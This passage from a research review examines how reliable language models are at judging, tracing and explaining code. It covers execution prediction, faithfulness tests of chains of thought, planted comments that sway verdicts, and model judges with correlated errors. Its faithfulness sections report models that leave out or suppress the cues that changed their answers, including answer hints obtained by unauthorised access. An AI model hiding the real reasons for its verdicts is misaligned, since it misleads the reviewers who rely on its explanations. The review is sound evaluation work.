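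A wrong answer about the values doesn't prove that the model had no good route to the output. One of the programs, rewritten here in a shorter form, reads a string S of zeros and ones:

```
a, b, total = 0, 0, 0
for c in S:
    if c == '0': a, b = 1, a + b
    else:        a, b = b, a + 1
    total = total + b
print(total)
```

The long input is "01" repeated 501 times, which makes 1,002 passes through the loop. Working through the first few repetitions by hand gives a pattern:

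```
repetitions of "01":   1    2    3    4
total:                 2    6   12   20
```

After k repetitions, total is k(k + 1). For k = 501, this gives 501 × 502 = 251,502, the correct output. Someone who proves the pattern by induction has a better argument than someone who simulates a thousand passes. Someone who only extrapolates from four terms gets the same number without a valid argument, so the output doesn't show whether the reasoning was valid. The question about the middle of the run is harder to answer from the pattern because it is about the values after 501 passes, which is 250 repetitions and one extra zero. The formula therefore needs a correction: 250 × 251 + 500 = 63,250.

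Chen, Bucur and colleagues note that a model may simulate the updates, derive a formula or recognise a familiar algorithm, and that accuracy alone cannot show which it did. The questions about values also require several numbers to be right at once, in a fixed format. But room for reasoning clearly matters. At its minimum reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol still predicted 46 per cent of the short outputs correctly, but only 8 per cent of the values inside the loop and 13 per cent of those after it.

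Most of the benchmark consists of familiar contest programs, and real library code can be far harder. On 30 inputs to a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and none of those 6 were about intermediate values. The other models and settings answered none correctly. One routine isn't enough to judge library code in general, but the result suggests that the 93 per cent may not apply beyond programs like those in the benchmark.

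Training may contribute to these mismatches. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) points out that if training rewards only the final answer, a model gets the same reward for a right answer whether its steps are sound or contradict the program. The paper's method also rewards each intermediate value that agrees with a real run. The paper claims that this effectively eliminates right answers reached through flawed reasoning. That claim is too strong, because rewards make good steps more likely but cannot guarantee them on a new program.

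Steps in a fixed form are easier to check but may reduce accuracy. *CWM* (2025) reports that the model correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the outputs in CRUXEval when it reasoned in ordinary prose, and about 88 per cent when it wrote a full line-by-line trace. Software can compare every line of such a trace with a real run, but it can't do this with prose because prose has no fixed form. The traces were also less than half as long as the prose on average.

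### Inputs that break a wrong program

A model can support a verdict of "incorrect" with an input on which the program fails. Software can easily check this by confirming that the input obeys the limits in the specification, running both the program and a known correct one on it, and comparing the results.

Take a program that is supposed to pack a bag with the most valuable items that fit. It works greedily, always adding the item with the highest value per kilogram that still fits. Many programmers, and probably many models, remember that this method can fail. Proving it takes actual numbers:

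```
capacity:   10 kg
item A:      6 kg, value 66   (11 per kg)
item B:      5 kg, value 50   (10 per kg)
item C:      5 kg, value 50   (10 per kg)

program:    takes A, then nothing else fits    total  66
best:       takes B and C                      total 100
```

Someone who remembers only that greedy methods are suspect can correctly say that this one is wrong. To find an input on which it fails, they must notice that taking A wastes 4 kg and choose the other items so that this waste makes the greedy result worse than the best possible one.

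*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) describes a test modelled on programming contests where participants look for inputs that make one another's solutions fail. The model is given the problem and one faulty program, and may submit a single input. Its score is the share of faulty programs that its inputs expose. The one-input limit prevents a model from succeeding by submitting many random cases for each program.

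*CodeHacker* (2026) reports that reasoning models do far better at such tasks than models that answer without extended reasoning. According to the paper, this is because a model cannot recall or guess the more complex inputs, such as a tree shaped to force a program into the deepest possible recursion, and has to construct them for each program.

An input that makes a program fail proves the program is incorrect, even if the model found it by a lucky guess. A model's failure to find such an input is much weaker evidence that it lacks an argument for its verdict. The overflow in Bloch's binary search, for example, is easy to prove, but the array needed to trigger it is too large for most tests.

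## Whether the explanation gives the real reasons for the verdict

Researchers can't tell a model's real reasons from its output alone, so they infer them from experiments. They change the question or the model's written working and see how this affects the answer. Most of these experiments use general multiple-choice questions rather than code. They also usually examine the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers, which users may never see.

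### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced the cue test in 2023. Someone could apply it to Bloch's binary search by asking a model for its verdict on the code, first without the comment "in production since 2009" and then with it. If the verdict changes from "incorrect" to "correct", the comment probably caused the change, and an explanation that doesn't mention the comment is unfaithful.

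Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran such a test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, once without a cue and once with each of six cues. All six cues for a question pointed to the same wrong option, chosen at random. Young counted an answer as influenced only if it changed to that option. The five cues that consisted of added text influenced the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the working in these runs acknowledged relying on the cue.

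The table also shows counts from a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and had a panel of three other models judge the unclear cases.

| Cue | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes" | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
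| Answer expected by the automatic grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor cue. The phrase search counts any working that mentions what the professor said, even if it then argues independently for the same option. Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the working depended on the cue. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from different definitions of acknowledgement. Young did not compare either method with human labels.

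The rates also depend on the model and on the wording of the cue, so no single figure can be quoted as the rate at which models hide their reasons. By Sonnet 4's count, the rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were not clearly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, although Yanda Chen and colleagues had reported only 39 per cent for it in 2025, and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's cues were more explicit than theirs, which may have made models more likely to mention them.

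People who see only the final answer learn much less about what influenced it. A rougher keyword count found that about 87.5 per cent of the workings mentioned the cue, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. Another possible explanation is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply that gives just a letter has no room for reasons.

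A cue test can show that an explanation left out something that changed the answer, but not that the explanation is complete, because a model may report the planted cue and omit other influences. Young ran each question only once without a cue, so some answers may have changed by chance, or because a sentence was added, whatever it said.

Cues that help may be reported even less often than cues that mislead. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If the same is true of code, a model's explanation would rarely mention an accurate comment that the model relied on, and its verdicts would not reveal this reliance until a comment was inaccurate.

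### Altering or erasing steps

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues developed a different kind of test, which changes the model's written reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted a mistake, and then had the model answer from the altered text. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it independently of the reasoning. The effect of these changes on the answer varied a great deal from task to task.

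Suppose a model judges a binary search incorrect, and its written reasoning includes the claim that low + high can wrap to a negative number. A researcher changes this claim to "the sum always fits", and the model still answers "incorrect". The original claim may have had no effect on the verdict, but the model may also have corrected the altered claim without writing the correction down. A changed verdict would not be conclusive either. It would show that the model follows the text it is given, but the original verdict may still have had a different cause.

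Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tried to avoid this problem by changing the model itself. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes its working and answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers take one sentence of the working and adjust the model's weights, the numbers set in training, until that sentence becomes less probable.
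3. They check that the model still answers unrelated questions as before.
4. They ask the original question again and have the model answer without any working.

If the answer changes, they conclude that the model relied on the erased information. They count a whole explanation as faithful if erasing any one of its sentences changes the answer.

In tests of four models with up to eight billion parameters on four sets of questions, erasing a sentence changed the answer for 22 to 71 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model and the questions. Inserting a mistake changed it for 16 to 65 per cent. Erasure changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

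Tutek and colleagues regard their rate as a lower bound on faithfulness, because the answer may stay the same even when the explanation is faithful, if the erasure failed or the model had another way to reach that answer. But the rate could also be too high, because some answers may have changed by accident. A typical erasure also changed between 0.5 and 5 per cent of answers to other questions. An explanation has about five sentences, and it counts as faithful if erasing any one of them changes the answer, even by accident.

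The study also compared faithfulness with plausibility. People rated how well individual sentences supported the model's answer, and their ratings barely correlated with how much the erasures affected it (0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). So readers could not reliably tell which sentences had mattered to the model.

This method would be hard to use on explanations of code. Tutek and colleagues chose questions about facts because facts are easier to erase than arithmetic. A step such as "the sum exceeds the largest int" combines arithmetic with knowledge that the model uses for many other programs. They also tested only small models that are not reasoning models.

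### Labels made by people

Both kinds of test require running the model again, and the second also needs access to its working or its weights. A reader with a single explanation would prefer to judge it from the text. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label 1,183 explanations that four models wrote for questions on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions.

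| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts labelled 23 per cent of the explanations for right answers unfaithful, and nearly half of the explanations for wrong answers faithful. That fits the distinction between the two faults, but the labels don't fully separate them, because the experts could not observe how a model reached its answer and had to rely on visible signs. About 42 per cent of the unfaithful labels were for arguments that seemed to justify an answer fixed in advance. Nearly all the rest were for breaks in the reasoning, such as skipped steps. A skipped step makes an argument incomplete, but the model may have skipped the same step when it reached its answer.

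Shen and colleagues then tested eleven automatic methods against the labels. A model judge asked whether the whole explanation was faithful had an average F1 score of about 62 out of 100, compared with 45 for inserting mistakes. The comparison favours the judge because the judge looks for the same kinds of signs in the same text as the experts did. Inserting mistakes tests whether the answer depends on the text, so its low score may partly reflect the labels rather than the method.

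### Do equivalence verdicts follow the text or the behaviour?

Much of the evidence on code concerns only the verdict. One suspicion is that models judge two programs equivalent when they look alike and different when they don't. EquiBench, a collection of 2,400 program pairs that Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) published in November 2025, allows a partial test of this. For the first version, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave the pairs to 17 models and asked them to answer only "Yes" or "No".

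Two groups of pairs are especially useful because their equivalent programs look very different. In one group, a compiler rearranged programs for graphics processors to make them run faster. These programs are written in CUDA, an extension of C++. In the other, a superoptimizer replaced the instructions in short assembly programs with faster ones and proved that the result was the same. Assembly language is the readable form of machine instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

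| Model | CUDA, equivalent | CUDA, different | Assembly, equivalent | Assembly, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0 | 94.0 | 57.5 | 99.0 |
| o3-mini | 27.5 | 90.5 | 69.5 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.5 | 93.0 | 44.0 | 94.5 |
| o1-mini | 2.5 | 99.0 | 50.0 | 98.5 |

A model that judged every dissimilar pair of programs to be non-equivalent would score 0 on the equivalent CUDA pairs and 100 on the non-equivalent ones, and o1-mini came close to that. Mondal found the same imbalance in *QuantumSemEval*, with 13 models and 260 pairs of quantum programs.

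The imbalance could also have causes other than similarity. One input can show that two programs differ, but equivalence has to hold for every input, so even a competent and careful judge would find equivalence harder to recognise. A model that loses track of a long program may also answer "No" by default. That could contribute to the imbalance on the CUDA programs, which average 437 lines, but the assembly programs show it too and average only 14.

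A better test uses programs that look almost the same but behave differently. In one CUDA program, many threads, which are copies of the same code running side by side, share a small array:

```
tile[i] = x[c];            // each thread fills part of the array
__syncthreads();           // wait for all threads
s += A[...] * tile[j];     // each thread reads the whole array
__syncthreads();           // wait before the next refill
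```

o3-mini correctly judged this program equivalent to a simpler one without the shared array. Li and colleagues then removed the first waiting instruction, so that a thread could read parts of the array that nobody had filled yet. In another version they removed the second, so that a fast thread could overwrite values that a slow one still needed. The model judged both versions equivalent to the simpler program. These are only two edits to one program, but the errors are what one would expect if the model compared the broken versions with a familiar pattern.

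Results on a larger group of C programs support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In each pair, one version lacks a piece of code that the other has. That code could never run in the equivalent pairs, but it did run in the others. The amount of missing text is a poor guide to whether a pair is equivalent, so a judge that relied on similarity would give nearly the same answer every time and score about 50 per cent. The models averaged 47.9 per cent, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38.5, well below chance, so something other than similarity must have contributed to its errors.

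Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2025) report in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* that models did little better on such questions than older metrics that only match text. But similar accuracy doesn't prove that the models used a similar method. The EquiBench prompt asked for no explanation, so its results cannot show whether an explanation would have been faithful. All the models in the first version are now more than a year and a half old.

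### Comments and names that move a verdict

Researchers have also planted cues in code. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one right and one wrong human-written solution per problem. They removed the existing comments and asked six models whether each solution was correct, then added cues that leave the program's behaviour unchanged and asked again. The simplest cue was a comment at the top that read "correct code". The table shows its effect on the Python programs, in per cent. The last column can be calculated from the other two because half the programs were right.

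| Model | Right programs approved | Wrong programs approved | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 → 92.2 | 36.9 → 49.0 | 70 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 → 88.1 | 36.5 → 48.2 | 69 → 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 → 82.8 | 19.3 → 34.7 | 77 → 70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0 → 83.3 | 16.5 → 41.9 | 75 → 67 |

The comment made every model more likely to approve programs. It slightly raised overall accuracy for Claude and Llama, because both had been rejecting many correct programs. A benchmark that reported only overall accuracy would have hidden the bias or made it look like an improvement.

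Other cues had different effects:

- Comments describing the wrong task lowered GPT-4o's approval of correct Java programs from 86.5 to 59.8 per cent.
- Comments such as "I'm new to coding" lowered Claude's approval of correct Python programs from 64.2 to 53.2 per cent. Claims that an expert had written the code usually had little effect.
- Replacing variable names with 24 random letters raised Gemini's approval of wrong Python programs from 36.5 to 48.2 per cent. People would probably find such code harder to trust.
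- Adding eight functions that the program never calls raised the same figure to 53.4 per cent.

When the researchers told Gemini to write test cases before judging, the effect of the "correct code" comment on wrong Python programs fell from 11.7 to 6.7 points. But the model's accuracy without any cue also fell, from 71.6 to about 67 per cent.

Similar cues affect how well models predict a program's output. Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, had 17 models predict the output of short Python programs without writing out any working. False comments lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points, false messages in print statements by 13.3, and plausible but wrong hints about the result by 11.1. Replacing names with neutral ones lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on programs written by people, but by only 2.4 on generated programs whose functions were already called f, so the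 models had evidently been using the meaningful names.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced these losses but did not remove them. Three reasoning models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were less affected by most of the changes, but wrote two to three times as much reasoning to resolve the contradictions. The accuracy figures depend only on the predicted output, so we can't tell from them whether the models' reasoning mentioned the false comment and rejected it, or relied on it without saying so.

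The same gap limits the study by Moon and colleagues. They asked for step-by-step reasoning but scored only the verdicts. A changed verdict shows bias, but to show that an explanation was unfaithful, someone would have to check whether it mentioned the comment that changed the verdict. If a model explained that "the header describes this as correct code, so I assume the loop bounds are right", its verdict would be biased but its explanation would be faithful. Of the experiments with numerical results above, those by Young, by Tutek and colleagues, and by Shen and colleagues assessed explanations, but not explanations of code. EquiBench and the two studies of planted cues in code measured verdicts or predicted outputs.

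An explanation can also contain a cue without identifying it. In the use-after-free example from Hu and colleagues, the model repeated an outdated comment as if it were a fact about what the function does. A search for the word "comment" would miss the cue in that explanation, although a reader who compared the explanation with the code could see where the false claim came from.

### When an unfaithful explanation is good enough

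A good reply to all this is that the validity of a proof does not depend on how its author came to believe the conclusion. Mathematicians often guess a result first and find the proof later, and nobody rejects the proof for that reason.

In one such case in EquiBench, Li and colleagues gave o3-mini a hint about the removed waiting instructions after it had missed them. The model then judged both versions different from the original and correctly explained how the threads interfere. The hint prompted the new verdicts, whether or not the explanations mentioned it, but the interference is real, so a programmer who understands the explanation can confirm it in the code and repair the program.

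The reply works best for verdicts of "incorrect", where the reader only has to confirm that one input fails. For a verdict of "correct", someone has to check that every step of the argument holds and that no case is missing. A proof checker can do this if the argument is a formal proof.

Ordinary explanations rarely allow such a complete check. They contain claims like "the caller never passes a null pointer" about code the reader may not have, and readers tend to check a few steps and trust the rest. For the unchecked steps, it matters a great deal whether the model examined the calling code or inferred the claim from a reassuring comment. If a model can write an equally convincing argument for whichever verdict a comment suggests, a convincing argument from it is hardly evidence that the program is correct.

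## Using a model to check a model's judgment

The easiest way to check a model's verdict on code is to get more output from a model. A user can ask for reasons along with the verdict, repeat the question several times, or ask a different model. These checks need no tests or proof tools, but they also come from language models, so they help only if they are wrong about different programs than the original verdicts are.

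### Asking for reasons

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) tested whether models judge code more carefully when they have to give reasons. They used correct programs from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, and from QuixBugs, a set of 40 classic algorithms. They showed three models a task description and a program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. One prompt asked only for "Yes" or "No", another also asked for an explanation, and the longest also asked for a repair if the answer was "No". The table shows the percentage of these correct programs that each model recognised as correct.

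| Model | Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict only | 52.4 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| | With explanation | 22.0 | 38.2 | 50.0 |
| | With explanation and repair | 11.0 | 30.9 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict only | 59.1 | 66.5 | 72.5 |
| | With explanation | 56.7 | 64.9 | 75.0 |
| | With explanation and repair | 53.0 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Verdict only | 78.0 | 56.9 | 80.0 |
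| | With explanation | 69.5 | 66.1 | 77.5 |
| | With explanation and repair | 67.0 | 55.3 | 75.0 |

Jin and Chen write that accuracy consistently fell as they asked the models for more, but their table shows a large and consistent fall only for GPT-4o. Gemini's accuracy fell by at most about 6 points between the shortest and longest prompts, and Claude's by at most about 11. Asking Claude for an explanation raised its score on MBPP from 56.9 to 66.1 per cent.

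The experiment included no wrong programs, so a model that answered "Yes" to everything would score 100 per cent. The experiment measured only false alarms, and can't show whether asking for reasons also prevented false approvals.

The same problem affects the two alternative prompts in the paper. One tells the model to list what the code must do and then check the code against each item. The other tells it to describe separately what the program should do and what the code does, then compare the two. Neither asks for a repair. Compared with asking only for a verdict, these prompts raised recognition in 14 of 18 combinations of model, prompt and collection, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three. GPT-4o's score on HumanEval rose from 52.4 to 85.4 per cent with the comparison prompt, but its score on MBPP fell from 63.7 to 48.3 per cent with the list prompt. The higher scores could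 reflect better judgment or just a greater tendency to approve code.

Jin and Chen's follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), paired each correct program with a faulty version, so it measured both the percentage of wrong programs approved and the percentage of correct programs rejected. The HumanEval results below list these two figures in that order.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
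|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 / 26.2 | 0.0 / 58.5 | 0.0 / 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4 / 26.2 | 1.2 / 34.1 | 0.6 / 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5 / 25.6 | 7.3 / 23.2 | 5.5 / 34.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7 / 35.9 | 14.6 / 31.1 | 4.9 / 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 / 57.3 | 6.7 / 86.6 | 6.1 / 84.1 |

The longest prompt made every model stricter, with fewer false approvals and more false alarms. On MBPP, GPT-4o approved almost no wrong programs, down from 19, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. That is about 14 extra false alarms for each false approval avoided, in a collection where half the programs are wrong. The ratio would be worse if most of the programs were right.

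The exact rates are less reliable than the direction of the change. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o rejected 47.6 per cent of the correct HumanEval programs in the first study and 26.2 per cent in the second.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 false alarms. Nearly half were broad claims that the algorithm was wrong, often without an input on which it would fail. Another 14 per cent relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task description, 13 per cent were claims of a boundary error, and 12 per cent were based on a misreading of the description. The researchers suggest making the model quote the violated requirement and give a failing input, which would be a simple template for evidence.

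Even when a model rightly rejects a program, its explanation can be wrong. One function in the study counts the digits of n, presumably by dropping the last digit on each pass. Its loop continues while n is not 12, when it should continue while n is not 0. The model explained that the loop stops too early on all three test inputs. Two of them behave very differently:

```
12345    -> 1234 -> 123 -> 12                       stops too early
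11223305 -> 1122330 -> ... -> 112 -> 11 -> 1 -> 0   never reaches 12
```

The loop runs forever on the second input and the third, 4123459. The study nevertheless presents this explanation as right about the symptom (incorrect output) and wrong about the cause, because it described a wrong value as missing logic. A programmer would probably call the symptom wrong and the cause right, since the explanation did point to the faulty loop condition. GPT-4o did this labelling. Depending on the model and collection, it labelled 91 to 100 per cent of explanations for correct rejections as naming the right symptom, but only 38 to 75 per cent as naming the right type of bug. The example suggests that neither range is a good measure of how useful the explanations are.

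The researchers then used the models' proposed repairs to reconsider each rejection. Software ran the original and repaired programs on tests, and overturned the rejection if the original passed and the repair either behaved the same or failed. On HumanEval, the average false alarm rate fell from 54.8 to 16.3 per cent, while false approvals rose by 1 to 2 percentage points for four of the five models. Some of the tests came with the benchmark, and correct programs pass those by design, so a user without such tests should expect a smaller improvement.

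### Requiring ten answers to agree

A model may give different answers to the same question. In the termination study, Sultan and colleagues used this variation to decide when a model should abstain. They collected 20 answers per program and drew ten at random. If all the definite answers among the ten agreed, they accepted that verdict; otherwise they recorded "unknown".

| Model | Score, one answer | Score, ten agreeing | "Unknown", one answer | "Unknown", ten agreeing |
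|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 26% | 30% |

Qwen3-32B's score rose almost thirteenfold, mainly because the competition deducts 32 points for a wrong "terminates" but none for "unknown". Suppose a model answers "terminates" for 100 programs and is right about 90 of them. Then suppose it withholds 20 of those answers, 8 of which are wrong:

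```
answers all 100:   90 × 2 − 10 × 32 = −140
withholds 20:      78 × 2 −  2 × 32 =   92
```

The model gives up 24 points for 12 right answers and avoids losing 256.

Checking for agreement helps decide which answers to withhold, but it can only detect errors that vary between attempts. The table below treats the ten answers for one program as independent draws and assumes that the model always gives a definite answer.

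| Chance that one answer is right | All ten right | All ten wrong | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | almost 0% | 18% |
| 70% | 3% | almost 0% | 97% |
| 5% | almost 0% | 60% | 40% |

The rule nearly always withholds the verdict when the model's answers vary, but it accepts a wrong verdict more often than not when the model makes the same mistake 19 times in 20. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports this kind of repeated error on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, each model's repeated answers still agreed strongly, with average scores of about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude on a scale up to 1. These figures are rough because the sample had only 46 questions.

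Voting also takes ten times as many model runs and leaves more questions unanswered. Qwen3-32B gave no answer for 23 per cent of the 2,328 programs, or about 535. If "unknown" counts as an error, the model's F1 score on non-terminating programs falls from 0.78 to 0.59. The unanswered programs are probably harder than average, and may be the ones users most needed help with. The competition's rules don't penalise unanswered programs, but in a company somebody would have to examine them. Agreement on a verdict also doesn't supply a valid witness.

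### Asking a separate model judge

Many comparisons of model judges don't separate false approvals from false alarms. For example, *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tested 26 models on choosing the better of two pieces of code, which a judge can do without knowing whether either piece is correct. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, reports that judges' decisions depend on the choice of model, the form of the task and the prompt. The experiments with planted comments showed that these decisions also depend on text that doesn't affect what the program does.

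A model judge can be useful even when it assesses its own work. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged 527 formal specifications it had written for programming-contest problems. Test cases had shown that 191 were wrong. The model approved 49 of these (26 per cent) and rejected 26 of the other 336 (8 per cent). Keeping only the specifications it approved would have raised the share of good ones from 64 to 86 per cent.

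Newer models did much worse at reviewing changes to whole projects. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models 2,180 finished changes from 140 open-source Python projects to review. Half were wrong, and each wrong change was paired with a correct one that the same coding agent had made for the same request. The models could write and run their own tests, with up to 60 model calls per review, but could not see the hidden tests that decided which changes were correct. The table gives the error rates for four of the models.

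| Judge | Wrong work approved | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of false approvals here, but it rejected correct work almost as often as wrong work. A judge that rejected 58 per cent of changes at random would have done about as well. Claude Opus 5.5 was somewhat better than chance, but its approval adds little evidence that a change is correct. If 20 of every 100 changes were wrong, Opus 5.5 would approve about 15 of them and 74 of the 80 correct ones, leaving aside reviews that reached no decision. About 17 per cent of the approved changes would then be wrong, compared with 20 per cent before review.

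In Jin and Chen's follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved fewer than 3 per cent of the wrong HumanEval programs. The kind of bug probably explains much of the difference. The HumanEval programs were short functions with planted faults. The wrong changes in BOBA came from agents that had submitted the work as finished, so they had probably already fixed the obvious mistakes, and some of the changes broke a feature that the request never mentioned. The BOBA review is therefore harder than a review of randomly chosen bugs, but closer to what a second agent would face in practice. However, models wrote the specifications from the hidden tests, and no human has reviewed them all, so some work may count as wrong because of a detail that the judge could not have known.

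False alarms may be less harmful when rejected work goes back to an agent instead of a person, who would have to read each one. Cuadron and Gupta deliberately told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that some of their correct work had failed. In about 98 per cent of cases, the work still passed after the unnecessary repair. The number of false alarms may also depend on who wrote the code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that all eight judges it tested underestimated the correctness of human-written code.

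### How shared mistakes weaken agreement

Adding judges works well only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs are wrong, each judge approves 40 of the wrong ones, and a program passes only if every judge approves it. If the judges err independently, each additional judge removes four fifths of the wrong programs that remain. Suppose instead that 20 of the wrong programs fool every judge, and that each judge also approves 20 of the other 180, independently of the rest. Each judge is as accurate as before, but the panel is much weaker because adding judges never removes the 20 programs that fool them all.

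| Judges | Wrong programs passed, independent errors | Wrong programs passed, 20 fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 8 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 20.0 |

In the second case, the third judge removes only two more wrong programs and later judges remove almost none, but false alarms still accumulate. If each judge independently rejects 10 per cent of the correct programs, five judges together reject 41 per cent.

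Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each independently write a program from the same missile-defence specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that coding agents wrote in three languages, all of which had passed 200 preliminary tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their errors had been independent.

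The most common mistake was geometrical. Part of the specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them:

```
points:                     (0, 0), (6, 0), (3, 1)
smallest circle around them: centre (3, 0),  radius 3
circle through all three:    centre (3, -4), radius 5
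```

The points fit if the permitted radius is 4, but these programs report that they don't. A model that makes this mistake when writing code might also approve it when reviewing code, although the experiment didn't test this.

Ron and colleagues then took the majority vote of every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, but one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419, so voting removed the unusual errors but had almost no effect on the shared one.

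A wider range of problems gives a similar result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected solutions to 224 problems from twelve models. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain they would expect if errors were independent. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the gain was less than 30 per cent of that expected, so using different models helps. However, the calculation treats all tests as equally difficult, and some of the shared failures may have occurred because the tests were hard.

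The newest models also tend to fail on the same tasks. In BOBA, each of ten agents worked through 280 series of 20 requests. All ten failed on their first attempt at 16 per cent of the series, or about 45. Cuadron and Gupta calculate that if the failures were independent, this would have happened on fewer than one series. Differences in difficulty must explain part of this overlap too, but a second model's opinion still doesn't help a user if both models fail because the program is hard.

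Better models may still share each other's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers to grade the others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked mistakes they shared with the grader as correct.

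A majority vote can even do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

Most of this evidence comes from writing programs and answering questions, so the overlap between two particular judges of code could be larger or smaller. To measure it, a team can give both judges programs with known faults and count how many of the first judge's mistaken approvals the second judge shares. In the example with 200 wrong programs, the second judge would share 20 per cent of them if the two judges were independent, and 56 per cent if every model wrongly approved the same 20 programs.

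## Explanations written to a fixed template of evidence

Adding a second model helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Another way to make a model's verdict more reliable is to prescribe what its explanation must contain. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested this with detailed templates for coding agents. They call the method semi-formal reasoning, because the agent writes ordinary prose but must state its premises, trace the relevant code and draw its conclusion from the traces. The agent can open any file in the project but can't run the project or its tests.

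### The template applied to two Django patches

A patch is a set of changes to a program's files. Django, a Python framework for websites, had a bug in how it printed two-digit years for dates before the year 1000. Here are two proposed repairs to the method y(), which returns the last two digits of the year:

```
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]      # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)         # patch 2
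```

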